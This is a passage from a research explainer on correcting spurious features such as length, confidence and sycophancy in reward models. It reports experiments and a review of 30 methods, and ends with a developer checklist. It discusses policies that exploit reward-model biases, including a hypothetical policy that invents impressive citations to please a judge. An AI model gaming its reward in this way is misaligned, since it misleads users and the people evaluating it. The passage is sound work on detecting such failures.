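| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

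It is less clear that optimisation moved from length to confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues describe. Hedges and explanations take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them directly, however the reward model scores confidence. The model may also answer factual questions better when it has more tokens to work towards the answer. Training on the length penalty alone, with no reward model, would help to separate these possible causes. The result is bad for users whatever the cause. The experiment also covers only one small model, with penalties chosen by hand.

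They also tested two published corrections on five reward models under best-of-n selection. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates the average reward at each length with a smooth curve and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new correlation was larger than the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

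The effects on quality were mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its starting value in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points in one case. The other correction subtracts a direction in the reward model's internal representation. Three of the people who developed it, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, also worked on this test. It still improved true reward for four of the five models. These corrections therefore often help, but a pooled correlation near zero is not enough to identify the cases where they do.

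### Thirty methods and a strict standard

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to certify success. For five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-n tests just described. The papers on another 12 measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not report what happened to other spurious features. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure how the true quality of the policy's outputs changed.

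The criticism is strong for those 13, because their evidence comes from distributions that the policy may leave. It is weaker for the 12 that reported improvements. A spurious feature, by definition, adds nothing to true value once the other features are known, so if true reward rose, a change in some spurious feature did no net harm. The change still matters because nobody measures true reward exactly. A win rate judged by a language model can rise *because* answers became more confident, in which case the apparent improvement is part of the bias. A developer with a better measure of quality, such as checked answers to factual questions, has less need to prove that nothing else changed.

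Success is also hard to certify. When features are correlated, correcting one almost always changes the averages of several others at least slightly. The test is whether a change exceeds its margin of error, which shrinks as the sample grows, so a large enough study will detect some change in nearly every case. Even if no feature has changed, testing ten independent features with a 5% error rate for each gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer real changes, and they mention tolerances based on the size of the change as an alternative. These tolerances seem more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether confidence rose enough to mislead people.

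The review therefore shows that most of these methods are unproven. It does not show that they merely moved the bias elsewhere.

### Checking the optimised policy

The results suggest a check that a developer can run before relying on a correction:

1. Choose a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model, and a list of features that includes at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
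2. Optimise the same reference policy against the original reward and against the corrected one.
3. Measure quality and every listed feature on both sets of outputs, and record how the spread of the reward changed.
4. Repeat with a reference policy from a different model family.

If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the feature. An improvement at half strength suggests the full correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information. For DPO, the developer compares policies trained with and without the correction.

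Best-of-n is the way to run the check that takes the least work, because both rewards can rank the same responses. With 3,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, the language model writes 48,000 responses, and at most 6,000 need measuring. If the two rewards select independently, this gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 3.6-point drop in accuracy from around 50%. They will often pick the same response, so fewer prompts may be enough. When there is no answer key and experts have to read the outputs, measuring quality takes the most work.

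Best-of-16 reaches a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, and the best-of-8 tests of PRISM and CARP reached 1.2. A correction that passes at these levels could still fail under reinforcement learning that moves the policy much further, so the final check has to use about as much optimisation as the developer plans to use. The GRPO experiment took 12 training runs of 600 steps on a model with 3 billion parameters, and running the same design on a large model would cost far more.

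The check can miss a feature that isn't on the list. Suppose a length penalty leads a policy to cite impressive-sounding sources, and nobody is counting citations. If the citations are false and the quality measure includes fact-checking, measured quality falls and the developer learns that something is wrong, but not what. If the judge also rewards citations, the policy passes. Developers can look for such features by taking the method that Movva and colleagues used on preference data and applying it to pairs of outputs, one from each policy, to see which differences stand out.

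Averages can also hide a change in a feature that *is* on the list. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it states 90% confidence in the correct answers and 70% in the wrong ones. After a correction, it states 80% confidence in every answer. Its average confidence is unchanged, but users can no longer tell which answers to trust from the confidence it states.
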